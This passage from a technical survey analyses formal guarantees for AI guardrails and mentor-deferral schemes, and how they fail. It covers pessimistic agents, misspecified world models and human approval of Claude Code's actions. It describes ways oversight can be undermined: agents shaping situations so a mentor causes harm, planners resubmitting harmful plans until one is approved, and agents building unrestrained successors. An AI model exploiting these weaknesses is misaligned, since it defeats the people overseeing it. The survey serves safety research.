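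*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines idealised agents that represent ignorance as a set of possible probabilities, and concludes that this representation doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. The stakes have to justify that assumption, and they are low for most unfamiliar actions.

*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post, therefore suggests being pessimistic only about selected questions. An agent could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie and use ordinary averages for everything else. That would allow much more novelty, but the designers would have to specify in advance which questions matter. The main attraction of the original theorem was that they didn't have to. The post also argues that an agent that is too pessimistic fails gracefully rather than catastrophically. This argument is fair for an agent that writes reports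 but weaker for one that patients depend on.

### The coin-flip example

Even a very pessimistic agent does not always end up behaving just like its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the agent chooses heads or tails at every step, with a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. At every level of pessimism β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

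This follows from the performance result. The mentor's policy is always worth 3/4, so the value of the agent's policy must approach at least 3/4. The agent's plans involve no randomness, so after choosing tails it has to make up the loss. If it alternated from then on, its value at γ = 0.9 would be about 0.737, because the lower reward comes first. To reach 0.75, it has to choose heads more often than tails over the following steps. At γ = 0.9, the proof guarantees about 51 percent heads. An agent that has learned the payoffs would presumably choose heads almost every time.

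An observer who tests for a slight bias towards heads will therefore become 99 percent certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. If the mentor made all the choices, this would happen with only a small probability. So β doesn't control how closely the agent resembles the mentor. Cohen and Hutter accept this and suggest that we might welcome it, since heads clearly pays more and the mentor picks tails half the time.

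The example also reveals a weakness in the safety theorem. A program can check with little computation whether the observer has just become 99 percent certain, so at high enough β the agent will probably not be the first to cause that event. Since the event is certain to happen, the mentor must usually cause it, with an ordinary choice of heads that completes a record the agent has already biased. This is harmless in a coin game, but in a hospital an agent could leave patients in a condition where a doctor's normal practice causes a disaster that the doctor would never have caused alone.

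Trusting the mentor to avoid a catastrophe therefore means trusting the mentor in situations the agent has created. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) raise this concern about their own successor to the 2020 agent. They write that researchers need to study how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event when each mentor takes over a situation shaped by other policies' earlier actions.

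### From the ideal agent to a usable one

Nobody can run the 2020 agent except with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it by listing every possible future up to a horizon. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. With only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are about 10⁴¹⁴ futures, and the algorithm must evaluate each one under every model in the credible set. The algorithm also lets the worst model change from one step to the next, which can make it more pessimistic than the agent it approximates.

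Estimating the uncertainty also takes a lot of computation. Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, calls for more efficient methods and develops one for Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches a margin of uncertainty to each prediction. The standard computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points. The time his method takes grows only slightly faster than the number of data points, but the method doesn't apply to world models that are arbitrary programs.

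*Safety cases for Pessimism* outlines a version that developers could train. An adversary learns a world model that predicts the lowest possible rewards for the agent while still fitting the data almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside this model, where it can try lying and tampering and receive the punishment the adversary predicts. Allowing the adversary's model to fit the data less closely corresponds to raising β. This version's safety depends on the adversary finding the dangerous models, whereas the theorem's credible set includes them by definition.

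Ebtekar and Cohen simplify the agent itself, which plans with the ordinary posterior average instead of searching for the worst model. However, its world models allow rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number, while the real rewards stay between 0 and 1. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the average value of its best policy drops to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever from now on, that value is at most 1 − (L + 1) × p. With L = 1,000, a probability of 0.2 percent is enough to trigger the handover, because the design in effect assigns a very large loss to harm. The agent also hands over to a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn from the mentor's actions.

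Unfamiliar situations set off the trigger because the prior covers all computer programs, including programs that reproduce the past and then switch to −L at a moment specified by a short rule. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that checks for an event E. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a constant that depends on the programming language, the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor does. Ebtekar and Cohen don't estimate C.

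This guarantee is stronger than the one from 2020 because it has no failure allowance and L doesn't depend on the prior of the true model. The proof uses only the prior and the observed history, so the safety result holds even if the true model isn't among the candidates, although the performance result does require it to be. Protection also continues after the first precedent. If L is a thousand times the required size, the agent's own policy can't cause E until at least the 37th time that E happens. The performance result now has a rate as well, and the agent's shortfall against its best mentor becomes negligible on almost all steps.

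The new agent is still uncomputable, and it still can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If an outcome requires abilities that no mentor has, the agent may never be allowed to achieve it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided formal verification can show that these mentors are safe. They also warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks its restraint, and that a mentor who takes over afterwards may be unable to stop the successor.

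## How often the mentor is asked and what happens when the mentor is wrong

A hospital that puts a doctor on call as the mentor needs to know how many questions to expect. The 2020 agent's probability of deferring goes to zero in the long run, but that doesn't give the number of questions in a finite run. Three other lines of work bound that number, each under different assumptions about the mentor and the world. Two of them also bound the agent's *regret*, the reward it loses over a run compared with some reference policy. If regret grows more slowly than the length of the run, the average loss per step goes to zero as the run gets longer.

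### Mistakes that can't be undone

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a two-action example of why trial and error fails. An agent earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes b, it falls into a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world, a and b are swapped. The agent can't find out which world it is in without trying an action. Whatever rule it uses for its first choice, it has at least a 50% chance of falling into the trap in one of the two worlds. Over a million steps, its expected loss in that world is at least about 500,000, and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the run.

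Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming either that no mistake is permanent or that the world resets after each episode. Some papers, like the 2020 one, judge the agent only from the state it has reached, so an agent in the trap counts as a success. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

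If the mentor knows which action is the trap, the agent only has to ask once. The agent sees the mentor take the other action, and neither of them has to experience the trap.

### A finite list of worlds

Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses. Each one pairs a world model, with finitely many states and actions, with a description of the mentor's behavior in it. In every hypothesis, the mentor never enters a trap and takes a best long-term action with probability above some minimum ε. The agent drops any hypothesis whose posterior probability falls below a set threshold. It draws a hypothesis at random according to the posterior and follows the best policy for it over a stretch of steps. Before each action, it checks that the mentor has some chance of taking that action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If not, the action could be a trap, so the agent delegates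 the step to the mentor.

In the two-action example, the mentor always takes a under one hypothesis and always takes b under the other. The hypotheses differ on both actions, so the agent delegates once, and the mentor's choice rules out one hypothesis.

The limit on delegations grows as the fourth root of the planning horizon, which is 1/(1 − γ) steps for a discount factor γ. If the horizon increases from 10,000 steps to 100 million, the limit grows only tenfold, and the guaranteed average regret falls to a tenth of its earlier value. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so the agent can perform far better than a mentor who only occasionally takes the best action. The limit on delegations can fail because the agent may drop the true hypothesis by mistake, but the probability that it holds approaches 1 as the horizon grows.

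The guarantee gets much weaker as the list of hypotheses gets longer. With 1,024 hypotheses (as many as in the bandit simulation), ten actions and ε = 0.1, the number multiplying the fourth root is more than a million. If we take the unspecified constant in Kosoy's formula to be 1, the regret bound is then too loose to guarantee anything for horizons below about 10²⁰ steps.

### Imitating the mentor

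The oracle paper took its credible set from the imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues, which needs a countable list of candidate policies, with positive prior weight on the mentor's real policy, but no world models. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any credible candidate assigns to it, and asks the mentor the rest of the time. Suppose the mentor is a doctor and there are two credible candidates. One has the doctor prescribing drug X 70 percent of the time and drug Y 30 percent, and the other says 40 and 60 percent. The agent then prescribes X 40 percent of the time and Y 30 percent, and asks the doctor the remaining 30 percent.

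With θ_t for the probability of asking at step t, |A| for the number of actions and w for the prior weight of the mentor's real policy, the result is:

E[Σ_t θ_t³] ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The sum runs over the agent's whole life, so the probability of asking has to shrink, but the number of questions can still grow without limit. If θ_t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, while the expected number of questions would reach about 2,000 after a million steps and keep rising. Hölder's inequality implies that the expected number of questions in T steps is at most S^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where S is the right-hand side of the bound.

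Cohen and colleagues tested the agent in an invented travel agency, where it learns to choose restaurants for three fussy clients. It has about half a million candidate policies, and a client quits once the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the agent asked the mentor an average of 487 questions per run, about 4 percent of the times a client needed a restaurant, and no client quit. The theorem's bound on questions is far looser. With equal priors and the experiment's α = 10⁻¹⁴, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the bound allows a question at every step in runs of up to about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps.

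They also limit the probability of events that would have been unlikely if the mentor had acted throughout, but that limit is just as loose. In the travel agency, it is below 100 percent only for events that the mentor would cause with a probability under roughly e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no posterior, because computing one is intractable in complex worlds. At each step, the agent sees a situation described by n numbers and either acts or asks the mentor to show what they would do. It never observes rewards. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run.

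The agent needs some way to apply an answer to a situation it hasn't asked about. The assumption that allows this is *local generalization*. Write π(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) for the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there. Then for some constant L and any two situations x and x′:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also safe for a 3.1 mm spot in the same place.

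This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent whose questions become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, which is consistent with L = 1. The safe action varies independently from section to section. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the rest it guesses wrong about half the time, so it takes about 450,000 risky actions and has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

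The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy comes from a sufficiently simple class. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class allows every combination of actions. Policies of the form "treat if the marker is above some cutoff" have a VC dimension of one because, given two patients, no cutoff treats only the one with the lower marker. If the VC dimension is finite and the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places, both how often the agent asks and the added chance of catastrophe over the whole run go to zero as the planned run gets longer. If an adversary chooses the situations, the result still holds when the class meets a stricter condition.

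The algorithm keeps a weight on each policy in the class and usually acts on a policy drawn according to those weights. It asks the mentor at random steps and shifts weight away from policies that disagree with the answers, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks whenever the mentor hasn't taken the proposed action in any sufficiently similar situation, which limits the harm from each mistake.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that also have to earn reward in a world with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. As the planned run gets longer, the limit on their agent's questions grows more slowly than in the 2024 result, but the limit on its added chance of catastrophe also falls more slowly. They measure regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting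 point, so if the mentor reaches the good state and the agent reaches the trap, every later step adds to the regret. The proof splits regret into how much worse the agent's situations are than the mentor's and how much worse its actions are in those situations. Avoiding catastrophe limits both. If the agent's total added chance of straying into worse situations is small, it loses at most that chance times T, the number of steps on which it could have earned reward.

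### A worked count

In the 2025 result, the number of questions the agent asks the mentor in a run of T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature, the exponent is 3/4, which gives about 31,600 questions in a million steps. In a run of that length, the agent treats a situation as familiar if it is within 0.001 of one where the mentor took the same action. The formula allows about 32 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.001 (with L = 1), so the total risk is at most about 3 percent. In a run of 100 million steps, it allows 100 mistakes with a tenth of the risk each, for a total of 1 percent. The total risk is lower in longer runs because the agent sets a stricter standard for what is familiar.

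These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, and the logarithm alone would multiply the 3 percent by about ten. Even with that simplification, the count is discouraging for situations with many features:

| Features | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps | 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 (10%) | 31,600 (3%) | 1 million (1%) |
| 10 | 6,600 (66%) | 534,000 (53%) | 43 million (43%) |
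| 100 | 9,600 (96%) | 934,000 (93%) | 91 million (91%) |

With ten features, the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question falls to 1 percent only in runs of 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues admit that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n, the number of features, is large. The agent learns only from questions, and it needs a huge number of them to cover a space with many dimensions. Plaut and colleagues expect that existing data from the mentor would help considerably.

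The share also falls only across runs of different planned lengths. Within a run, the agent asks its random questions at a constant rate, so the mentor gets as many in the last hour as in the first.

The three results compare as follows. For Kosoy, the length of the run means the planning horizon.

| Result | What the agent starts with | What the mentor must do | Growth in questions when the run is 10,000 times longer |
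|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | A finite list of worlds and mentors | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | 10 times |
| Cohen and colleagues | A countable list of mentor policies | Follow a policy on the list | At most 460 times |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025), 1 feature | A simple class of policies and a measure of similarity | Follow a policy in the class | 1,000 times |
| The same, 10 features | The same | The same | 6,600 times |

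The bounds that grow most slowly require the strongest assumptions. None of these bounds would help a hospital plan its staffing, although the travel agency case suggests that the actual number of questions can be far below the guaranteed maximum.

### What similarity means for off-data actions

Plaut and colleagues' agent acts alone only if the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation. This is good for safety, but it also means the agent can't find a treatment that the mentor doesn't use.

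The safety of this rule depends on how it measures distance. A measure that ignored the transporter found only in humans would have put the animals in the fialuridine studies close to the patients, so the agent would have treated the patients as familiar. If risk jumps sharply at some dose or spot size, local generalization fails unless the description of the situation puts the two sides of the jump far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description, but it needs exact distances to the situations it has already asked about. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still a major open problem.

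### When the mentor makes a mistake

A mentor's error affects the three agents differently. Kosoy's agent assumes that the mentor never enters a trap. If the mentor is a doctor who enters one even once, because of tiredness, the posterior of the true hypothesis drops to zero, since the action had zero probability under that hypothesis. Only hypotheses under which the action was safe remain.

Cohen and colleagues' agent treats the mentor's slips as part of the mentor's policy. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any policy in its credible set assigns to that action. So as long as the mentor's real policy is in the set, the agent is no more likely than the mentor to make a given slip in a given situation.

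Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with its mentor, so their guarantee is only as good as the mentor. A doctor who causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 decisions would cause about 100 in a million decisions, and an agent that does nearly as well is almost certain to cause at least one in that time. For the mentor to have a 99 percent chance of making a million decisions without a catastrophe, its error rate has to be about one in 100 million. Plaut and colleagues write that if no mentor for some application is almost always safe, perhaps it is better to avoid the application.

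### Acting and approving

In all three results, when the agent defers, the mentor chooses the action. Many deployed systems instead ask a person to approve the agent's proposed action. The theorems don't cover that arrangement, and Cohen and Hutter warned that a mentor who is only asked for permission may miss a danger that the same mentor would have avoided when acting.

When the mentor's role is to approve plans, the planner also gets repeated chances. Suppose a doctor overlooks the danger in 5 percent of harmful plans, independently each time. If the planner submits 50 different harmful plans, the chance that the doctor approves at least one is 92 percent. A planner that searches for plans people like would need fewer attempts. A doctor who chooses the treatment without seeing any plan avoids this problem, although the agent can still influence the situation in which the doctor chooses.

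A hospital could have the doctor choose a treatment rather than approve one. It would hide the agent's proposal, ask the doctor what they would do, and give the agent's treatment only if the two match. This takes more of the doctor's time and rules out any treatment the doctor wouldn't have thought of.

### How well people approve

The best recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93 percent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

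Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. In each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, with no decline in longer sessions.

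Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing human approval with that classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and people may be more careful when their own files are at stake. But the miss rate was 86 percent, so people could do much better and still be poor approvers.

Anthropic's data from real use also support this, though less clearly. Among sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. A model graded the sessions. They weren't a random sample, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

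Users reject 39 percent of the whole plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of its requests to run individual commands. Plans come up less often and give the user more to disagree with. It's unclear how many of the rejections concern safety, since a user may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem.

A builder could undermine a Bayesian guardrail by implementing "defer to the mentor" as a button that overrides its refusals. If people approved blocked actions as readily as the testers approved dangerous commands, 86 percent of the harmful actions the guardrail caught would go ahead. A warning that the guardrail has already refused the action would probably make people more careful, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test that. The classifier in Claude Code has a similar weakness, because the program can return to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

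### Delay and workload

The theorems assume that each step ends only after the mentor has answered, and that no answer takes more time or resources than another.

Real agents can produce questions faster than a person can answer them. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions in parallel and checking in only when needed. Suppose four agents each act once every five seconds, for a total of 2,880 actions an hour. At the 3 percent rate from the one-feature example, the mentor gets about 91 questions an hour. If each takes 30 seconds to answer, the mentor spends about 46 minutes of every hour answering questions. With ten features, answering one hour's questions would take about 13 hours.

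If those 91 questions were requests for approval, the mentor would reach the 50th in about 33 minutes. After 50 requests, Anthropic's testers caught only 5 percent of dangerous commands. Choosing an action may keep people more alert than approving one, but it also takes longer.

People who can't keep up with requests for approval find ways to stop them. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. If a guardrail requires approval too often, users may turn it off and lose its protection.

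Grouping questions reduces the burden on the mentor. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2021 system from Hoque and others that starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and stops when it falls below a lower one. The system asks more questions in total but interrupts the person less often.

Grouping doesn't help if the situation changes before the answer arrives. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres if its mentor takes ten seconds to answer. The system has to do something in the meantime, and waiting is itself an action with a probability of harm. A coding agent can usually pause at little risk, but a car that stops in the fast lane may be in more danger than one that keeps driving.

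## When none of the candidate models is right

Without realizability, the true model can't be in the credible set, and the theorems no longer limit how far the worst credible harm can fall below the true probability of harm. The guardrail still computes posteriors that add up to one, so its output gives no sign of the problem.

When the data are independent and none of the candidates is right, Bengio and colleagues say that the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the lowest *relative entropy* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) to the true model. They don't prove this or restate the harm bound for this case. The short proof of the product rule would still work with a single closest candidate in place of the true model, but it would only show that the estimate eventually reaches that candidate's harm probability, which may be far below the real one.

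### The closest model can be wrong about harm

Relative entropy averages over everything in the data, so rare events count for little. Suppose a drug trial has two candidate models with equal priors, and neither is right (the figures are invented):

| Outcome | True frequency | Optimistic model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 69% | 69.99% | 54% |
| Mild reaction | 30% | 30% | 45% |
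| Severe reaction | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| **Relative entropy** | | **0.036** | **0.047** |

The cautious model is exactly right about severe reactions but fits the data worse overall because it overestimates mild ones. After 1,000 patients with outcomes at the true frequencies, the odds in favour of the optimistic model are about 78,000 to 1, even though ten of those patients had severe reactions and that model predicted one in 10,000. At α = 0.0001, the credible set contains only the optimistic model, and the worst credible harm is a hundredth of the true figure. More data from the same trial would increase the odds further.

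The oracle paper doesn't cover candidates that are nearly right, but its supermartingale argument extends to them. Suppose the true probability of each observation is never more than c times the probability under candidate i. The expected next value of 1/π_t(i) is then at most c times its present value, so with probability at least 1 − δ:

π_t(i) ≥ δ × π_0(i) / cᵗ at every time t

If c is 1.01, the guaranteed minimum is lower than the true model's by a factor of 2.7 after 100 observations and about 21,000 after 1,000. A good approximation therefore stays in the credible set for a short run, but no fixed α guarantees that it stays there indefinitely. If the same factor applies to harm, the true probability of harm is at most c times the highest probability of harm under any model in the set, as long as the candidate is in the set.

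### A fair coin with two biased candidates

Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the posterior never settles. Someone flips a fair coin repeatedly, and the only candidate models are a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time and one that lands heads 40 percent of the time. The two models have equal priors and are equally far from the truth.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads-biased model by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters. With ten more heads than tails, which is ordinary after 100 flips, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Because the coin is fair, the difference is a random walk that reaches every positive and negative value infinitely often. Each model's posterior therefore comes arbitrarily close to 100 percent and then to zero, again and again.

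Now suppose each candidate also predicts the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The heads-biased model predicts 1 percent and the tails-biased model predicts 40 percent, but the true probability is 20 percent.

| Heads minus tails | Posterior of the tails-biased model | Posterior average harm | Worst credible harm (α = 0.02) | Decision at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1% | admit |
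| 0 | 50% | 20.5% | 40% | reject |
| −10 | 98.3% | 39.3% | 40% | reject |

The guardrail alternates between confidently approving and confidently refusing the same action, even though the coin never changes. If one of the two candidates were true, that model would leave this credible set at some point in at most 4 percent of runs. With a fair coin, the tails-biased model is certain to leave eventually. Lowering α to one in a million only raises the excess of heads over tails needed to exclude it from 10 to 35, which is ordinary after about 1,200 flips. A guardrail that permanently discards any model that has dropped out would do worse, because in half of all runs it would discard the tails-biased model first and approve the action from then on.

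The posterior also concentrates more on one candidate as data accumulate. After 10,000 flips, there is about an even chance that the posterior odds favor one candidate by more than 900 billion to one. These odds only compare the candidates with each other. About 5,000 of the flips will be heads, which is 20 standard deviations from what either candidate predicts, so a simple test of fit would reject both. The builder could then add a fair coin to the list.

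That repair won't always be so easy. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes a learner that starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. The flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven runs, the learner has seen 85 heads in 127 flips and gives heads a probability of 67 percent, but the next 128 flips are all tails. The same error recurs at the end of every run and lasts twice as long each time. The learner considers every fixed bias, but none of them ever becomes a good approximation.

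### Whether anyone can check the list

The most serious objection to the method is that it is circular. To trust the guardrail, a builder has to know that for any action the planner might propose, some credible model predicts at least as much harm as the action would really cause. Anyone who knew that would already have the upper limit on harm from every action that the guardrail was supposed to provide. A test of fit can expose a list of models that fails on past data, as it does with the coin, but it can't test predictions about actions that nobody has taken. Adding more models helps only if the builder happens to add the right ones.

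In their 2026 paper on a trained predictor, Bengio and colleagues accept part of this, since their guarantee doesn't cover hazards that the posterior misses. They also warn that someone could engineer the prior or the data collection so that the posterior itself leads to harm.

Gelb argues that no AI can have an exact model of the world. An AI runs on hardware that is part of the world, so a complete model would have to include the AI, and no agent can hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has. A commenter replies that learning doesn't always require running the hypothesis. Suppose an unknown function returns either the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks, but one query about a fully connected network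 identifies the function. This is a fair point about learning, but it doesn't help a guardrail much, because the guardrail still has to compute how much harm the model predicts after identifying the right one.

A model can be wrong about nearly everything and still be adequate for safety. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique of guaranteed safe AI, compares the approach with the models that structural engineers use to estimate tolerances for buildings and bridges. Those models leave out a great deal, but people still rely on the structures designed with them. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) states the condition formally for a control system. Even if the true dynamics lie outside the model's range of uncertainty, the system stays safe as long as the model's worst-case assessment is at least as pessimistic as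 the truth for every state and action.

The tails-biased model meets this condition. It is wrong about the coin, but its 40 percent estimate is above the true 20 percent, so the guardrail is safe while that model is in the credible set. But the model eventually drops out, because its posterior depends only on how well it predicts coin flips. Harm-relevant accuracy is therefore enough for safety only if something other than predictive fit keeps the pessimistic model in the set. Nobody can verify the condition directly, because it refers to the true dynamics for every action.

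I think the objection refutes any claim that the posterior can be used to validate its own list of models. But it doesn't show that knowing enough about harm is as hard as knowing everything. A toxicologist can know that a drug damages mitochondria, and roughly how badly, without a complete model of the patient. In the oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues describe as an open problem how to get bounds from partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong, so that the list of models doesn't have to include a model of everything. Nobody has yet proved such a bound for their guardrail.

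### Slower updating

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) studies a regression model that assumes all data points are equally noisy when the noise varies. As the sample grows, the posterior moves to ever more complicated models instead of settling on a good simple one. So outside simple cases, a builder can't even assume that the posterior will find the closest candidate. One remedy is to keep the same candidates but give the data less influence on the posterior.

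Their remedy is a *tempered posterior*, which raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

tempered posterior of model i ∝ π_0(i) × P_i(data)^η

The Safe Bayesian method learns η from the data and tends to choose small values when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. At η = 0.1, ten extra heads move the odds in the coin example to only 1.5 to 1. Odds of 58 to 1 require an excess of 100 heads, which is ordinary after 10,000 flips, so the swings continue but take about 10,000 flips instead of 100. In the drug example, the odds against the cautious model after 1,000 patients fall from 78,000 to 1 to about 3 to 1, which keeps it in most credible sets. After 10,000 patients, they are back at 78,000 to 1. Tempering keeps a pessimistic model in consideration for longer, but it assumes that the closest candidate is good enough in the end.

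### Models that leave some things open

Kosoy, who developed *infra-Bayesianism* with Alexander Appel, described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a framework for dealing with non-realizability, the case where none of the candidate models is right. In this framework, a model can give a set of possible probabilities, such as "heads has a chance between 40 and 60 percent on every flip", instead of an exact probability for every outcome. The agent judges each option by its worst expected result over the set. The framework therefore treats some uncertainty as *Knightian*, meaning that the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities.

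Gelb illustrates the advantage with a bet on two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A powerful predictor chooses which one to ask, and a correct answer wins $1.10 while a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who treats the choice of question as unrelated to their mistakes sees a favourable bet. But the predictor asks a question they will get wrong whenever there is one, so they win only if they are right on both, which has a 25 percent chance. They lose an average of about 48 cents per round (0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1). An infra-Bayesian considers every way the predictor might choose, finds that any bet has a negative worst case, and refuses.

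*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves that such agents can learn. Each model assigns a convex set of distributions to every action, and the environment may pick any distribution in the set at each step, even in response to the agent's earlier actions. A model is true if the environment always stays within its sets, so several models can be true at once. For a household robot, a model might give exact probabilities for how objects move and only a range for how people behave. In a setting with finitely many states and actions, the agent's regret, measured against the best reward that a true model guarantees in the worst case, grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of episodes. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one can match its rate.

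This is a much weaker form of realizability, but the circularity remains. A model that rules out no possibility is certainly true, but it leads the agent to refuse every action. A useful model has to rule out some dangers, and the builder needs a reason to believe the model.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working infra-Bayesian agent. In one experiment, an agent chooses between two arms that pay out with probabilities of 30 and 70 percent. In a risky world, the better arm sometimes loses 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world.

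| Share of risky worlds | Agent (always takes the best-looking arm) | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, wrong prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The robust agent matches a Bayesian with the right prior in dangerous worlds and gives up far more reward in safe ones. But the Bayesian's candidate models always include both safe and risky worlds, so the experiment tests the effect of a badly weighted prior, not of a missing true model.

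### A margin around the fitted model

A builder can also fit one model and plan for the worst model in a ball around it, which contains every model within some distance r. The *total variation distance* between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the true model is within this distance r of the fitted one, the true probability of harm is at most the estimate plus r. In the drug example, the optimistic model is 0.0099 from the truth, so a ball of radius 0.01 raises its estimate for a severe reaction from 0.01 percent to 1.01 percent, which is above the true probability.

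The same margin applies to harmless actions, so r must be smaller than the rejection threshold or the guardrail refuses everything. With a margin of 0.01, the threshold must be above 1 percent. The builder must also know r. Appel and Kosoy note that most learning research of this kind trains an agent on the model at the centre of the ball, usually a simulation, and so assumes that the simulation is accurate. They add that realistic approximations are often inaccurate outside particular regions. A radius that is right for familiar doses may be much too small for a new one.

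*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating the model's prediction error during use and adjusting the safety estimate to account for it, because the error can make a safety filter overconfident in unsafe regions. The method depends on the error appearing in observations before it causes harm.

### Guarantees without a true world model

*Conformal risk control* doesn't need a correct model. It takes any harm score, even one from a bad posterior, and uses past cases to set the threshold. Suppose a hospital has 199 past proposals and knows whether each would have caused harm. It picks the highest threshold at which at most nine of them would have been both admitted and harmful. Counting the next case as a tenth, to be safe, gives (9 + 1)/200 = 5 percent. If the next proposal comes from the same source as the others, the chance that the guardrail admits it and it causes harm is at most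 5 percent.

The result is an average over proposals, so particular actions may be much riskier. It is also poorly suited to rare catastrophes, because a limit of one in a million requires 999,999 past cases, even if none of them involved harm.

*Consensus sampling* replaces the planner instead of the world model. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start with k generative models and assume that some s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output y from it. It then accepts y with probability

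(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give y) / (average of all k)

If the algorithm accepts nothing in R attempts, it gives no answer. With three models, two of them safe, if the models assign an output probabilities of 30, 0.01 and 0.01 percent, the algorithm accepts it about 0.1 percent of the time it is sampled. If the probabilities are 3, 2.5 and 2 percent, the algorithm accepts the output 90 percent of the time.

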